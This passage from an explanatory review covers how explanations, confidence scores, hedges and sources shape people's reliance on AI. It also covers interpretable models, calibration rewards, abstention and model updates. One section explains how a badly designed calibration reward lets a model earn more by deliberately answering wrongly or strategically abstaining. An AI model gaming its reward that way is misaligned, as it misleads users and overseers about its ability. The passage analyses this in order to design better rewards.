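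If the difference is real, the relative skill of people and the AI could help explain it. Bansal and colleagues made the two equally skilled, so people gained only by following the AI in the right cases. On the credit task, the AI was right about 71% of the time, while random guessing among the three categories would be right about a third of the time. If participants working alone were much less accurate than the AI, a display that simply persuaded them to follow it more often would have raised their accuracy. Higher trust in the combined group would fit this account, but it would also fit a group that had learned when the AI was reliable.

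The experiments also differed in how much people's errors overlapped with the AI's. Overlap limited the gain in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues. On beer reviews and LSAT questions, the AI correctly answered many questions that people found difficult, and people could correct some of its mistakes. An experimenter therefore needs to know where people and the AI each fail, as well as how often.

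The confidence scores also differed in how much they added to the explanations. In the two experiments on income and salary, the score was the model's class probability, which a patient user could have partly inferred from the balance of the bars in a SHAP chart. Schauer and Schnurr used Monte Carlo dropout to calculate certainty scores from how much predictions varied between runs. A SHAP chart of a single prediction does not show that variation, so these scores may have overlapped less with the explanations. None of these experiments tested whether this difference matters, but a study could easily do so by pairing the same explanation with two kinds of confidence score.

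Nearly all of the explanations identified influential features or words. Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users’ decisions*, note that most research on explainable AI has focused on this type. Such explanations rarely let a user verify the answer. The LSAT explanations were instead written arguments, but the researchers wrote one to support every possible answer, including the wrong ones. A reader could check the logic, though that might take as much effort as solving the question. The evidence against adding explanations to confidence scores therefore has little bearing on explanations that make checking easy, like the highlighted paths through mazes that reduced overreliance in earlier experiments.

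The amount of information may matter too. Jaki, Jussupow and Benlian (2025), in *Uncertainty-Awareness in AI-Augmented Decision-Making*, found that a moderate amount of uncertainty information best supported appropriate reliance. A larger amount also gave people a more accurate picture of the AI, but did not make it seem more transparent. This fits the salary experiment, in which recall figures and charts did not improve accuracy further. The credit task gave people only six facts about each case, which may have left them more attention for an explanation.

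The effect of explanations can also depend on the user. In another experiment with two tasks, the AI's confidence was the strongest predictor of whether people answered correctly, and explanations of individual predictions improved accuracy further when the AI was right. When the AI was wrong and had low confidence, those explanations reduced overreliance among people with a low need for cognition (how much someone enjoys effortful thinking) and increased it among people with a high one. An average over all users could hide both effects, and two experiments with different kinds of participants could reach opposite conclusions about the same display.

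Finally, the experiments measured different outcomes. Explanations improved people's understanding of the salary model but didn't make them better at finding its errors. Explanations also lowered agreement with the disinformation warnings, though accuracy remained unknown. In the restaurant with the explanation feature, trust rose while reliance fell. These results are compatible because trust, understanding, agreement and accuracy need not change together.

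A decisive experiment would include all four groups, pair people with an AI that fails on different cases than they do, and provide explanations that users can check quickly. It would also need many more participants. Detecting an interaction as large as the difference between two groups takes twice as many people per group as detecting the difference itself, and detecting one half as large takes eight times as many. At the scale of Schauer and Schnurr's plan, the smaller interaction would require 1,200 people per group instead of 150.

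## Language models that show reasoning, confidence and sources

A designer can show a classifier's confidence score without an explanation, or an explanation without the score. But a language model writes its answer and its rationale in the same fluent prose, and readers look for signs of confidence in all of it. A long explanation can seem well researched, and a flat statement can sound more certain than one that starts with "I think", even if nobody intended the length or wording as a signal. Length and wording may have little to do with how likely the model is to be right, and the rationale may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

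### Length and tone

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how well people can judge a model's answers from its text alone. The models, now old, were GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 for multiple-choice exam questions and GPT-4o for trivia. The 301 participants each read a model's answers to 40 questions and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. They never saw the model's own confidence, which the researchers calculated from its internal probabilities. The questions covered a wide range of model confidence, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time.

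One way to test confidence ratings is to pick one right answer and one wrong answer at random and see which has the higher rating. Random ratings would favor the right answer half the time. The models' own confidence favored it 75% to 78% of the time, but the ratings of people who read the models' ordinary explanations did so only 59% to 60% of the time. The models therefore had useful information about their own errors that was missing from their explanations. On the exam questions, people also overestimated the models' accuracy.

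In a second experiment, the researchers told the models to sound sure, somewhat sure or not sure and to write a long explanation, a short one or none. People were more confident when the models sounded surer and when the explanations were longer, although longer explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

A language model can add a false explanation to a correct answer. GPT-3.5 was asked what two carts have in common after they collide and stick together, and it correctly answered that it was their velocity. When told to sound unsure, it added that the carts might be moving in different directions, which is impossible if they are stuck together. When told to sound sure and be brief, it explained that velocity "is conserved in collisions", which is false because the conserved quantity is momentum. A reader who knows little physics cannot check either explanation and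 can judge it only by its tone.

Steyvers and colleagues then estimated the effect of matching the tone to the model's confidence. They selected the ratings where the two already matched, such as ratings of low-confidence answers with unsure wording. These ratings were closer to the models' accuracy and better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

However, participants' own answers to the exam questions did not become more accurate. Across the multiple-choice experiments, they gave the same answer as the model 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. Knowing that an answer is doubtful helps users only if they have a better one, can look for one or can leave the question open.

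### "I'm not sure, but..."

*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested verbal hedges with 404 people, who answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and could search the internet. Most participants also saw answers from what they believed was an AI search engine. The answers came from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, and the researchers chose questions it got right half the time. For two groups, the researchers added hedges to a random half of the answers.

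| What participants saw | Agreed with the AI | Correct answers | Intention to use the system (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% | 3.25 |
| Some answers with "I'm not sure, but..." | 74.8% | 72.8% | 2.91 |
| Some answers with "It's not clear, but..." | 77.6% | 67.9% | 3.36 |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% | – |

The evidence that first-person hedges ("I'm not sure") work better than impersonal ones ("It's not clear") is weak, although the paper concludes that the precise wording matters. Only first-person hedges significantly reduced agreement and improved accuracy compared with unhedged answers. But the two kinds of hedge differed significantly from each other only in how much people wanted to use the system afterwards. Impersonal hedges also had a clear effect within the group that saw them, where people agreed with 70.9% of the hedged answers and 84.7% of the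 unhedged ones.

The researchers placed these hedges at random, so they didn't indicate which answers were wrong. They could still improve accuracy because the AI was right only half the time. People without the AI got 74% of the questions right, so a user who searched independently instead of accepting its answer would gain about 24 percentage points. If the AI had been right 90% of the time, the same user would have lost 16 points. A hedge that makes users more cautious in general can therefore lower accuracy, unless it appears mainly on answers that are likely to be wrong.

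### Sources as evidence and as decoration

Citations let users check an answer, but they may also increase trust among users who never open them. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, participants said they had used the linked sources for 64% to 72% of the questions but clicked a link for only 31% to 35%. Some may have read only the titles. One participant assumed an answer was right if the title of a link agreed with it.

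Sohn, Hong and Park, in *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, cite earlier research in which even irrelevant citations raised trust. They tested whether hedges would make people check the source. Participants opened the source for 70% of the answers that began with "I'm not sure" and 30% of the others. After checking, they accepted 58% of the answers whose source matched the answer and 16% of those whose source was unrelated.

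That would be a useful effect, but the pilot had only six participants and its figures are odd. Together, they imply that people who had not opened the source accepted nearly every answer when the source was unrelated, but only about 62% when it matched. They should have had no way to tell whether the source matched.

Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight people in the United States who used AI at least weekly. The participants valued sources as proof, and some saw links as a sign that the AI had done research. But they admitted that they might not check a source when in a hurry, and one had received links to websites that did not exist. They preferred to see the relevant passage quoted beside the claim it supported. Readers can quickly check a claim against such a quotation, as with the highlighted sentence about Einstein's birthplace in Fok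 and Weld's example, but with a bare link they have to find the passage themselves.

In a survey of 1,000 American AI users by the same researchers, searching online and reading the sources the AI provided were among the most common ways to check an answer. Few methods were less common than asking the AI how confident it was.

### Written reasons compared with probabilities

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared explanations with probabilities on visual puzzles and LSAT logic questions. The participants were university students with backgrounds in science and technology.

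In a first study, explanations made 27 students more confident without making them more accurate. The students solved visual puzzles in three stages. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw the AI's answer, and was 48.8% after they also saw an explanation, which was either text or a heat map. Their confidence barely changed when they saw the answer, but rose from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5 after the explanation.

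A second study assigned 100 students to five groups, one of which had no AI. The AI was wrong on four of the ten puzzles, so each group that used it had only 80 chances to correct an error. Students who saw its written explanations made 13 corrections (16.2%), compared with 30 (37.5%) for students who saw its probability for each option. The differences between the four groups with AI were not statistically significant (p = 0.055), so the result does not establish that fluent explanations hide errors.

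Even a significant difference would have been hard to interpret, because one group may have faced more obvious errors. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older Anthropic model, supplied the answers for the group with written explanations, while a specialized neural network supplied those for the group with probabilities. The researchers also selected the puzzles for each group to keep the AI's accuracy at 60%.

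On the LSAT questions, ChatGPT-5 supplied all the answers, probabilities and AI-written explanations. Its answers were again right 60% of the time. Each group had 20 students.

| What students saw | Followed the AI when it was right | Corrected the AI when it was wrong | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
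| Answer and expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and AI's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Students who saw the AI's explanations were significantly more accurate than every other group and were the only ones to do better than the AI. They scored 24 percentage points higher than students who saw only its answers. About 16 of those points came from following right answers more often, and 8 from correcting more wrong ones.

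The evidence for better error correction is weaker than the paper suggests. The paper reports the same test statistic (H = 22.30) for error correction and overall accuracy, which is unlikely for two different measures and may be a copying mistake. A rough calculation from the percentages, treating every answer as independent, gives a p-value of about 0.07 for the differences in error correction.

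Bansal and colleagues had found no significant benefit from adding explanations to confidence scores on LSAT questions. The result may differ here because the prompt for ChatGPT-5 asked for a sentence or two about every answer choice, perhaps making the options easier to compare. The explanations were also compared with unreliable probabilities, since the model often assigned very high ones to wrong answers. Cohen and colleagues note that their two tasks differed in several ways at once, so they cannot say why explanations did better on one than on the other. None of their groups saw explanations and probabilities together, so the experiments do not test the combined design.

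### Flawed reasoning for a right answer

In *Seeing the Reasoning*, Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) combined rationales with statements of confidence or doubt. Each of the 68 participants asked a mock chatbot six factual questions and decided whether to accept its answers. Half of the rationales contained a deliberate error. Some rationales ended with a confident sentence, such as "I am confident in my reasoning", some ended with a doubtful one, and the rest had neither.

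Participants accepted 94% of the answers with sound rationales and 86% of those with flawed ones. They accepted 96% after a sentence expressing confidence, 84% after one expressing doubt and 91% with neither. It made no significant difference whether the rationale appeared immediately, after a delay or only when they clicked a button.

These figures are weak evidence about overreliance, because the chatbot's answers all seem to have been correct. In the paper's example, a user asks whether Miami is on the American West Coast. The chatbot correctly says no in both versions, but the flawed rationale first places Miami in California. If the other questions followed the same pattern, the experiment shows that flawed reasoning and expressions of doubt can lead people to reject correct answers. The paper also warns that a confident tone can lead people to accept wrong answers, but the experiment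 does not show this.

The paper also states that flawed rationales reduced trust more than showing no rationale, but its experiment had no group without rationales. The responses to its interview-style questions are more useful, as they indicate that some participants became wary when the reasoning contradicted the answer, even if the answer seemed right. That reaction is sensible for someone who cannot check the answer another way, and it suggests that developers should look for such contradictions before showing a rationale.

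### Marking doubt word by word

A single confidence score doesn't show which part of a long answer is doubtful. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* compared three levels of detail for showing uncertainty. Its 192 participants answered eight difficult medical questions with the help of GPT-4o mini, an older OpenAI model that answered half of them correctly. One group saw no uncertainty information. The second saw a score for the whole answer, and the third saw a diagram of arguments for and against the answer, with a score for each argument. The fourth saw individual words shaded, with darker shading where the model was less certain.

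More detailed uncertainty information did not make people more careful. Shading raised agreement with the AI from 67.4% to 73.0%, with similar increases for right and wrong answers. The diagram did not change agreement but reduced outside checking. People who saw it clicked on links for 32% of the questions, compared with 56% for people without uncertainty information, and searched the web for 25%, compared with 34%. Accuracy was between 62% and 66% in all four groups, with no significant differences.

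The researchers suggest that the diagram was clear enough for people to judge the answer without going elsewhere. Its users saved effort with no detectable loss of accuracy, but they still accepted about half of the wrong answers. When a model is confident in a wrong answer, people can't spot the mistake from its own scores. They can spot it by checking outside sources, so a display that discourages checking removes a safeguard.

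The level of detail may not have caused these differences. The diagram also gave people extra arguments, and one participant skipped checking because the tool seemed to have summarized all the key information. Unlike the other scores, the word scores measured how predictable each word was. A model may split its probability between "physician" and "doctor" even when its confidence in the fact is high, and a reader could mistake the resulting shading for doubt about the content.

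Designers can also remove doubtful content instead of marking it. *Hide or Highlight* (Do and Geyer, 2025) tested this with 148 people who read AI-written biographies. If the date and place in "moving to Paris in 1950" were doubtful, the system could highlight the phrase, delete it, or replace it with something vaguer, such as "moving to another country in the 1950s". Deleting the phrase or making it vaguer led to higher trust than highlighting it, without making the answers seem worse.

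Higher trust was at least partly justified here, because human annotators had identified the errors and the edited answers were more accurate. A system that had to estimate which statements were false would delete some true ones and leave some false ones in. Readers of a vague sentence also could not tell that the model's confidence had been low.

### Ratings before and after the truth comes out

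The experiment by Warren and colleagues was the largest, with 5,151 participants. Each saw one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about a houseplant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Depending on the group, the answer came with a confidence indicator, sources, sources plus a sentence expressing confidence or doubt, or none of these. Participants rated the chatbot, learned whether its answer was right, and then rated it again.

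At first, participants rated the accuracy of answers marked as high-confidence at 3.77 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.62 for those marked as low-confidence. The average rating for low-confidence answers was still above the middle of the scale, although some of these answers showed a confidence score of only 30%. Adding a sentence about confidence to answers with sources did not significantly improve any rating.

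This may be partly because people interpret confidence differently. Some interviewees took a percentage as the probability that the answer was right, while others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the source. One thought high confidence meant that the AI had already checked its answer: "you double-checked, you verified. So I wouldn't need to do that". Someone who reads 85% this way will check less than someone who expects about one in seven such answers to be wrong.

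Once participants knew whether the answer was right, the type of indicator no longer had a significant effect on their trust or overall impression. Correctness had a very large effect, with a difference in trust of 1.9 standard deviations. Indicators may still be useful, since they are meant for people who don't yet know whether an answer is right. But their effects were small even before participants found out, and the experiment measured opinions rather than decisions.

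Trust fell especially far when a high-confidence answer turned out to be wrong, and the researchers suggest that chatbots should err on the side of low confidence. However, high-confidence answers generally started with better ratings, so part of the larger fall may just be the loss of that advantage. Low scores also have a drawback, since an underconfident AI helped people about as little as an overconfident one in Li and colleagues' experiment with photographs of cities.

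### When users stop saying "I don't know"

Users who see hedges, scores or sources must still decide whether they know enough to answer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments, with 3,132 people, on how AI advice affects that decision. Participants were asked six questions about visual details in films, such as the color of a cartoon turtle, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose details that online text rarely mentions, so the advice, which came from the model Step 3.5 Flash, was almost always wrong.

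In the first two experiments, people without AI declined to answer 36% and 44% of the time. When they could ask the AI, these rates fell to 6% and 3%. In a later experiment, the advice appeared automatically and the rate fell from 35% to 1%, so the effect does not depend on people choosing to ask.

People without AI also gave more correct answers. In the later experiments, when no money was at stake, they were right on 27.5% of the questions, compared with 9.2% for people with AI. So the advice must have replaced some correct answers as well as some cases where people would have said they didn't know. Yet in the experiment that measured confidence, people with AI rated their confidence at 76 out of 100, compared with 30 for people without it.

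Financial incentives helped a little. In one experiment, some participants earned 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one, with a reminder before every question. Among people with access to AI, those with money at stake asked for advice less often, gave more correct answers, and declined to answer 8% of the time instead of 2%. But people without AI who faced the same payments declined 41% of the time.

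Marcoccia and colleagues argue that sensible delegation cannot explain these results, because the advice was usually wrong. That conclusion is too strong, because participants did not know the advice was wrong. When a right answer wins 10 cents and a wrong one loses 10 cents, it makes sense to answer if you are more likely to be right than wrong. In the experiment that measured confidence, participants who had AI advice and money at stake rated their confidence at 74 out of 100 on average. If that rating is read as a probability, answering was usually reasonable given what they believed, and their mistake was being so confident. Under these payment rules, they lost about 6.4 cents per question on average, while people without AI lost about 1.3 cents.

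This is a problem for designs that depend on users' own uncertainty. Users have to compare an AI's chance of being right with their own to decide when to follow it, and human-aligned calibration uses their stated confidence as an input. If seeing an answer more than doubles that confidence, a rating collected afterwards is no longer an independent judgment. A system that needs such a rating should ask for it before showing the answer and let users record that they don't know. Asking first keeps the rating independent but may not protect the final decision, since people who decide first sometimes follow wrong advice more often.

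A system can also avoid the problem by abstaining, which leaves users no answer to adopt, but this does not help when the model is confidently wrong.

The film experiments did not test whether hedges or confidence scores would make people more willing to say "I don't know". The medical experiment by Kim and colleagues suggests that hedges can restore a little doubt. In the group that saw first-person hedges, people's confidence in their own answers averaged 4.26 out of 5 when the AI hedged and 4.42 when it did not.

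## The cost in predictive performance

Adding an explanation or a confidence score to a finished model does not reduce its accuracy. SHAP and LIME explain the model's answers without changing them, and temperature scaling does not change which answer is most probable. Accuracy is at risk only when a developer builds a different model to suit the combined design, such as one simple enough for people to follow or one trained to output a confidence score.

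### Models that explain themselves

An explanation of a complex model can misrepresent how the model works. An interpretable model, such as a short list of rules, needs no separate explanation because users can follow the model itself. Many people assume that such a model must be less accurate than a black box, a model too complicated or too secret for users to follow.

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls this assumption a myth, particularly for data whose features have a clear meaning, such as a person's age. One of her examples is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. It needs more than 130 pieces of information, yet Rudin reports that three rules based only on age and past crimes are equally accurate. The length of the form also makes mistakes more likely. If clerks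 get 1% of entries wrong, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error.

Interpretable models can also help developers improve their data. Rudin worked with a team on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid. On any fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance. The team gained more by interpreting the results, correcting the data and trying again. A benchmark with fixed datasets cannot measure this benefit.

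Babic and Cohen (2023) share Rudin's distrust of explanations added afterwards, but warn that an interpretable model will sometimes be less accurate, including in medicine. This can happen when the model's form doesn't fit the pattern in the data. An additive model, for instance, adds up a separate contribution from each feature, so people can inspect each one separately. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that such models perform worse when the outcome depends mainly on combinations of many features.

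Suppose a machine fails whenever an odd number of its three switches are on, and all eight settings are equally common. No single switch or pair of switches gives any information about failure, so an additive model fitted to these data would give every setting a 50% chance of failure, even if it included contributions from pairs. The additive model predicts poorly here because of its form, since a decision tree that checks all three switches is also interpretable and would always be right.

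Images are a harder case, because a single pixel means little and neural networks have a large advantage over older methods. Rudin describes networks that classify a bird by comparing parts of the photograph with parts of training images, such as the head of a clay-colored sparrow. These networks were about as accurate as the ones they were based on. The comparisons are part of the computation, but a user may still not know why the network rates two heads as similar.

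### Interpretable models in recent benchmarks

*Challenging the performance-interpretability trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2025) found no strict trade-off between performance and interpretability for tabular data. Newer models have made that conclusion harder to defend. *TabAbax* (2026) reports the October 2026 results of TabArena, a public benchmark with 51 datasets and 99 methods. The strongest interpretable method in this selection is the explainable boosting machine (EBM), an additive model that can also include contributions from pairs of features.

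| Method | Elo rating | Expected wins against the EBM | Average reduction in error by switching to the best method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular (foundation model) | 1,957 | 98% | 4.4% |
| CatBoost (many decision trees) | 1,400 | 70% | 16.7% |
| EBM | 1,254 | – | 20.6% |
| Linear model | 988 | 18% | 33.8% |

A tabular foundation model is a neural network that has already learned from many tables and can make predictions about a new one without further training. Elo ratings come from pairwise comparisons. According to *TabPFN-3* (2026), a method rated 400 points higher should win 10 times out of 11. The third column gives the win rates that the same formula predicts for the other gaps.

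The ratings exaggerate the practical difference, because a win counts the same however small it is. The last column is more informative, but it gives relative reductions. If the EBM's error on some dataset is 10%, a 20% reduction lowers it to 8%. That difference might matter a great deal in cancer screening and very little in sorting emails.

The gap can also nearly disappear on a particular task. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026), in *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, compared ten models on survey data from 442,067 Americans, 5.7% of whom had had a heart attack. Given a random person who had had a heart attack and a random person who had not, the EBM assigned the first a higher risk 84.3% of the time. The best model, a foundation model called TabICL, did so 84.4% of the time. Scoring 88,413 people took the EBM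 0.1 seconds and TabICL more than 19 minutes.

The choice of features mattered much more than the choice of model. Earlier studies reported figures near 89%, but their data included a past diagnosis of heart disease and a chest scan, which are often consequences of a heart attack. Removing these two features lowered every model's score by about 5 points.

The two foundation models that Bin Tareaf and colleagues tested date from 2025, and both have ratings within 50 points of the EBM's on the October leaderboard. Their result therefore does not show that an EBM would match the newest foundation models on the same task.

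A developer who accepts a less accurate model may not get better understanding in return. Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022), in *It's Just Not That Simple*, trained models to predict which students would fail and which houses would sell for at least $645,000. The best black box and the best interpretable model differed by about one percentage point in overall accuracy on both tasks. But tax assessors could inspect only a quarter of the houses, so the relevant measure was the share of the top-ranked quarter that sold for at least that much. This share was 85% for the best black box and 78% for the best interpretable model. On the student data, the two were equal at 77%.

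Bell and colleagues then asked 168 people who worked in education and 168 who worked in real estate to predict a model's output and to name its most important feature. People did no better with interpretable models than with black boxes and found the interpretable models more confusing. Many who saw a decision tree assumed the feature at the top was the most important, although the instructions indicated otherwise.

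The black box in these tests was a random forest, which had the same 78% success rate on expensive houses as the decision tree. The study therefore did not test whether people understood the model that was 7 points better. Some participants also misread the question about the most important feature, so their answers may understate how well they understood the models.

These comparisons don't give a general figure for how much predictive performance is lost by using an interpretable model, so developers have to measure the loss on their own task. They should try several interpretable methods, because Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, tested 16 of them on 216 datasets and found no stable ranking for classification. Methods that search for the simplest possible model also took much longer to train. Rudin proposes that organizations introducing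 a black box should have to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same problem, so that outsiders can judge whether the black box is justified.

### What ensembles cost

Estimating uncertainty from several networks usually requires more computation without reducing accuracy. Five networks take about five times as much computation to train and run as one. Monte Carlo dropout requires training only one network, but ten runs per case take ten times as much computation as one. The same applies to sampling ten answers from a language model.

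Combining models often raises accuracy as well. In the benchmark's first results, *TabArena* (2025) reports an Elo rating of 1,450 for the best single version of LightGBM, another method based on decision trees, and 1,532 for a combination of several versions. At those ratings, the combination should win about 62% of comparisons with the single model. The combination took 2.64 seconds to make 1,000 predictions, compared with 0.33 seconds for the single model. These combinations are meant to improve accuracy, but they could also provide uncertainty estimates.

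An extra 2 milliseconds does not matter to a doctor who looks at one patient at a time. But generating ten long answers with a language model for every question may cost too much, so a developer might sample repeatedly only when a mistake would be serious.

### Why tests reward guessing

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can only raise the score. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) reviewed the tests in popular leaderboards and found that only WildBench gives even minimal credit for expressing uncertainty. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists Humanity's Last Exam and the programming test SWE-bench among the tests that give none.

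Suppose two models can each correctly answer 60 of 100 questions and would have a 25% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. One guesses on the other 40 and scores 70 on average, with an average of 30 wrong answers. The second outputs "I don't know" for those 40 and scores 60, with no wrong answers. A developer who chooses models by their scores will pick the first, even though the second is more useful to anyone who cannot check the answers.

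Subtracting a point for each wrong answer would reverse the order, since the guesser would score 70 − 30 = 40. Under that rule, a model gains from answering only if it is more than 50% likely to be right. If a wrong answer loses 3 points, the threshold rises to 75%. In general, with a penalty of *t*/(1 − *t*) points, answering is worthwhile only if the probability of being right is above *t*. Accuracy measured the usual way would fall, but only because the model had stopped making lucky guesses.

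### Rewards for stated confidence

The same incentive exists in training. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, receives a numerical reward for each, and adjusts to earn higher rewards. The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model state its confidence as well, and used the reward

*c* − (*q* − *c*)²

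where *c* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and *q* is the stated confidence. The squared term is the Brier score. It is a proper scoring rule, which means that the model gets the best average score by stating its true chance of being right.

Stating 100% confidence in an answer with an 80% chance of being right earns 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.60 on average. Stating 50% earns 0.55, and stating 80% earns 0.64, the maximum. A model that states the true probability *p* that its answer is right earns *p*² on average. More probable answers therefore earn more, so a model earns less by choosing a worse answer, even one it can be surer about.

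A reward for calibration alone would create that problem. Without the first *c* in the formula, the honest 80% answer would earn −0.16, while a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0% would earn 0, the best possible reward. Replacing the Brier score with a logarithmic penalty would create the same problem, even if the reward for correctness stays. An honest answer with a 50% chance of being right would then earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, and the deliberately wrong one would still earn 0.

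Damani and colleagues tested their reward on a small model, Qwen2.5-7B. They trained one set of versions on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs, and another on mathematics. A lower expected calibration error (ECE) is better.

| Training task and reward | Accuracy | ECE | Accuracy on other tasks | ECE on other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
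| HotpotQA, with confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| Mathematics, correctness only | 72.9% | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
| Mathematics, with confidence | 72.7% | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.25 |
| Mathematics, with confidence after a warm-up | 72.2% | 0.08 | 43.8% | 0.18 |

Rewarding confidence lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point on the kind of task the model had trained on, and greatly improved calibration. On other tasks, accuracy rose in one case and fell in the other. Calibration also improved on these tasks but remained poor, so users could not rely on the model's stated confidence there.

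The only large drop in accuracy came from the warm-up, in which the model first learned from 500 written examples of how to analyze its own uncertainty. The resulting model was the best calibrated of all, but its accuracy on other tasks was almost 9 points lower than that of the model trained with the ordinary reward. The researchers suspect that the warm-up made the model lose some of what it had learned earlier.

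Writing about uncertainty also makes answers longer. On HotpotQA, the model trained to state confidence used 249 tokens (words or parts of words) per answer, compared with 92 for the ordinary model. When told to skip the analysis and give only a number for its confidence, it used 113 tokens, and its accuracy was almost unchanged at 61.7%. Its ECE rose from 0.03 to 0.09, still far below the ordinary model's 0.37.

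Developers can avoid any loss of accuracy by leaving the ordinary model unchanged and training a second model to predict when the first is right. On mathematics, the second model scored a right answer above a wrong one 78% of the time, compared with 67% for the confidence stated by the model trained without a warm-up. The drawback is having to train and run two large models.

Later work has tried to preserve both accuracy and calibration. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) gives general conditions under which a model cannot gain by deliberately answering wrongly. It points out that a model can abstain instead of giving a deliberate wrong answer if the reward treats "I don't know" as wrong, since the model can then be certain of its score. *RL-ARC* (2026), which also uses the confidence a model expresses during its reasoning,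 aims to improve calibration "without substantially sacrificing accuracy", which allows for some loss.

### When passing on a case pays off

Abstention can raise or lower the number of correct decisions, depending on who decides the cases the model passes on. Suppose a model answers all 1,000 cases and gets 800 right. It is right on 630 of the 700 cases where it is most confident (90%) and on 170 of the other 300 (57%). The developer then has it pass those 300 to a reviewer.

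| Who decides the 300 cases | Correct among the 300 | Correct among all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| The model | 170 | 800 |
| A reviewer who is right 70% of the time | 210 | 840 |
| A reviewer who is right half the time | 150 | 780 |

The model's accuracy on the cases it answers is 90% in the last two rows. Reporting only that figure would make the system look better than before, even where abstention led to 20 more mistakes.

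The reviewer has to be right on more than 57% of these cases. A reviewer who is 70% accurate overall may still fall short, because cases that are hard for the model may also be hard for people. The developer therefore needs to test reviewers on the cases that the model would refer to them.

The cutoff matters too. Suppose the 300 cases include 100 that the model gets 72% right and 200 that it gets 49% right. A reviewer who is right 70% of the time on both groups should receive only the 200. The total number correct would then be 630 + 72 + 140 = 842, slightly more than before, and the reviewer would have a third fewer cases.

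### The most accurate model and the best partner

When a person chooses case by case whether to follow a model, the result depends on more than the model's accuracy. *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (2020) argues that predictable performance can be worth a small loss of accuracy.

In an invented example, a person has 100 questions to answer. Working alone, the person would get 70% right on any kind of question. Model A is right 80% of the time, and nothing distinguishes its good answers from its bad ones, so the person does best by always following it, and gets 80 right. Model B is right on 57 of 60 questions of a familiar kind and on 21 of the other 40, or 78% overall. A person who follows Model B on the familiar kind and answers the other 40 alone gets 57 + 28 = 85 right.

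The less accurate model is more useful only if the person using it knows where it is likely to be wrong. Someone who always followed the model would do better with A, the more accurate one. An accurate confidence score could make up for a small loss of accuracy by identifying the 40 doubtful questions.

*Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* proposes training models directly for the human-AI team's expected result, taking into account the person's skill and how serious a mistake would be. This improved the expected result on several real datasets. But those results depend on a model of how people decide when to accept a recommendation, and real users often accept wrong recommendations.

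### Updates that move the errors

People who have learned where a model fails can make more mistakes with it after it improves. Suppose a model labels 100 images and is right on all 80 taken by day and wrong on all 20 taken at night. Its users have learned to ignore it on the night images, which they label correctly 70% of the time, so together they and the model get 80 + 14 = 94 right.

An update raises the model's accuracy from 80% to 85%. The model is now right on every night image but wrong on 15 daytime ones. Users who keep their old habits get 65 + 14 = 79 right, 15 fewer than before. If the update had only corrected the model's answers on 5 night images, the same users would still get 94 right, and could do better once they noticed the improvement.

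*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) tested this with real users over 150 rounds. Halfway through, an 85% accurate model replaced an 80% accurate one. Teams did better after the update if the new model made no new kinds of error, but worse if it did. The paper also shows that training on more data alone can produce an incompatible update.

A confidence score could limit the damage, since the developer can update it along with the model. In the example, low scores on the 15 daytime errors would warn users. But users who have learned to trust the model during the day may no longer look at the score.

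Developers can also make updates more compatible by adding a penalty during training for errors that the old model did not make. This usually trades some accuracy for compatibility, because the penalty may rule out the most accurate new model. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) found that adapting the penalty to each user improved the trade-off by 12.7% on average when the researchers used the best version for each one. The gains varied widely, and some versions made the trade-off worse. In one dataset, groups such as husbands and wives stood in for individual users, so it is unclear how much real users would benefit. A hospital that personalized its updates would also have to test a separate model for each doctor.

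## The cost in security and privacy

Explanations and confidence scores show users how a model works and where it is likely to fail. Anyone with access to the system gets the same information, including people who may want to copy the model or learn about the people in its training data. Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 25 studies of attacks that use explanations. Thirteen tried to copy a model, nine tried to find out whose records were in the training data, and four tried to reconstruct private information about a person (one study did two of these).

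### What explanations reveal about people

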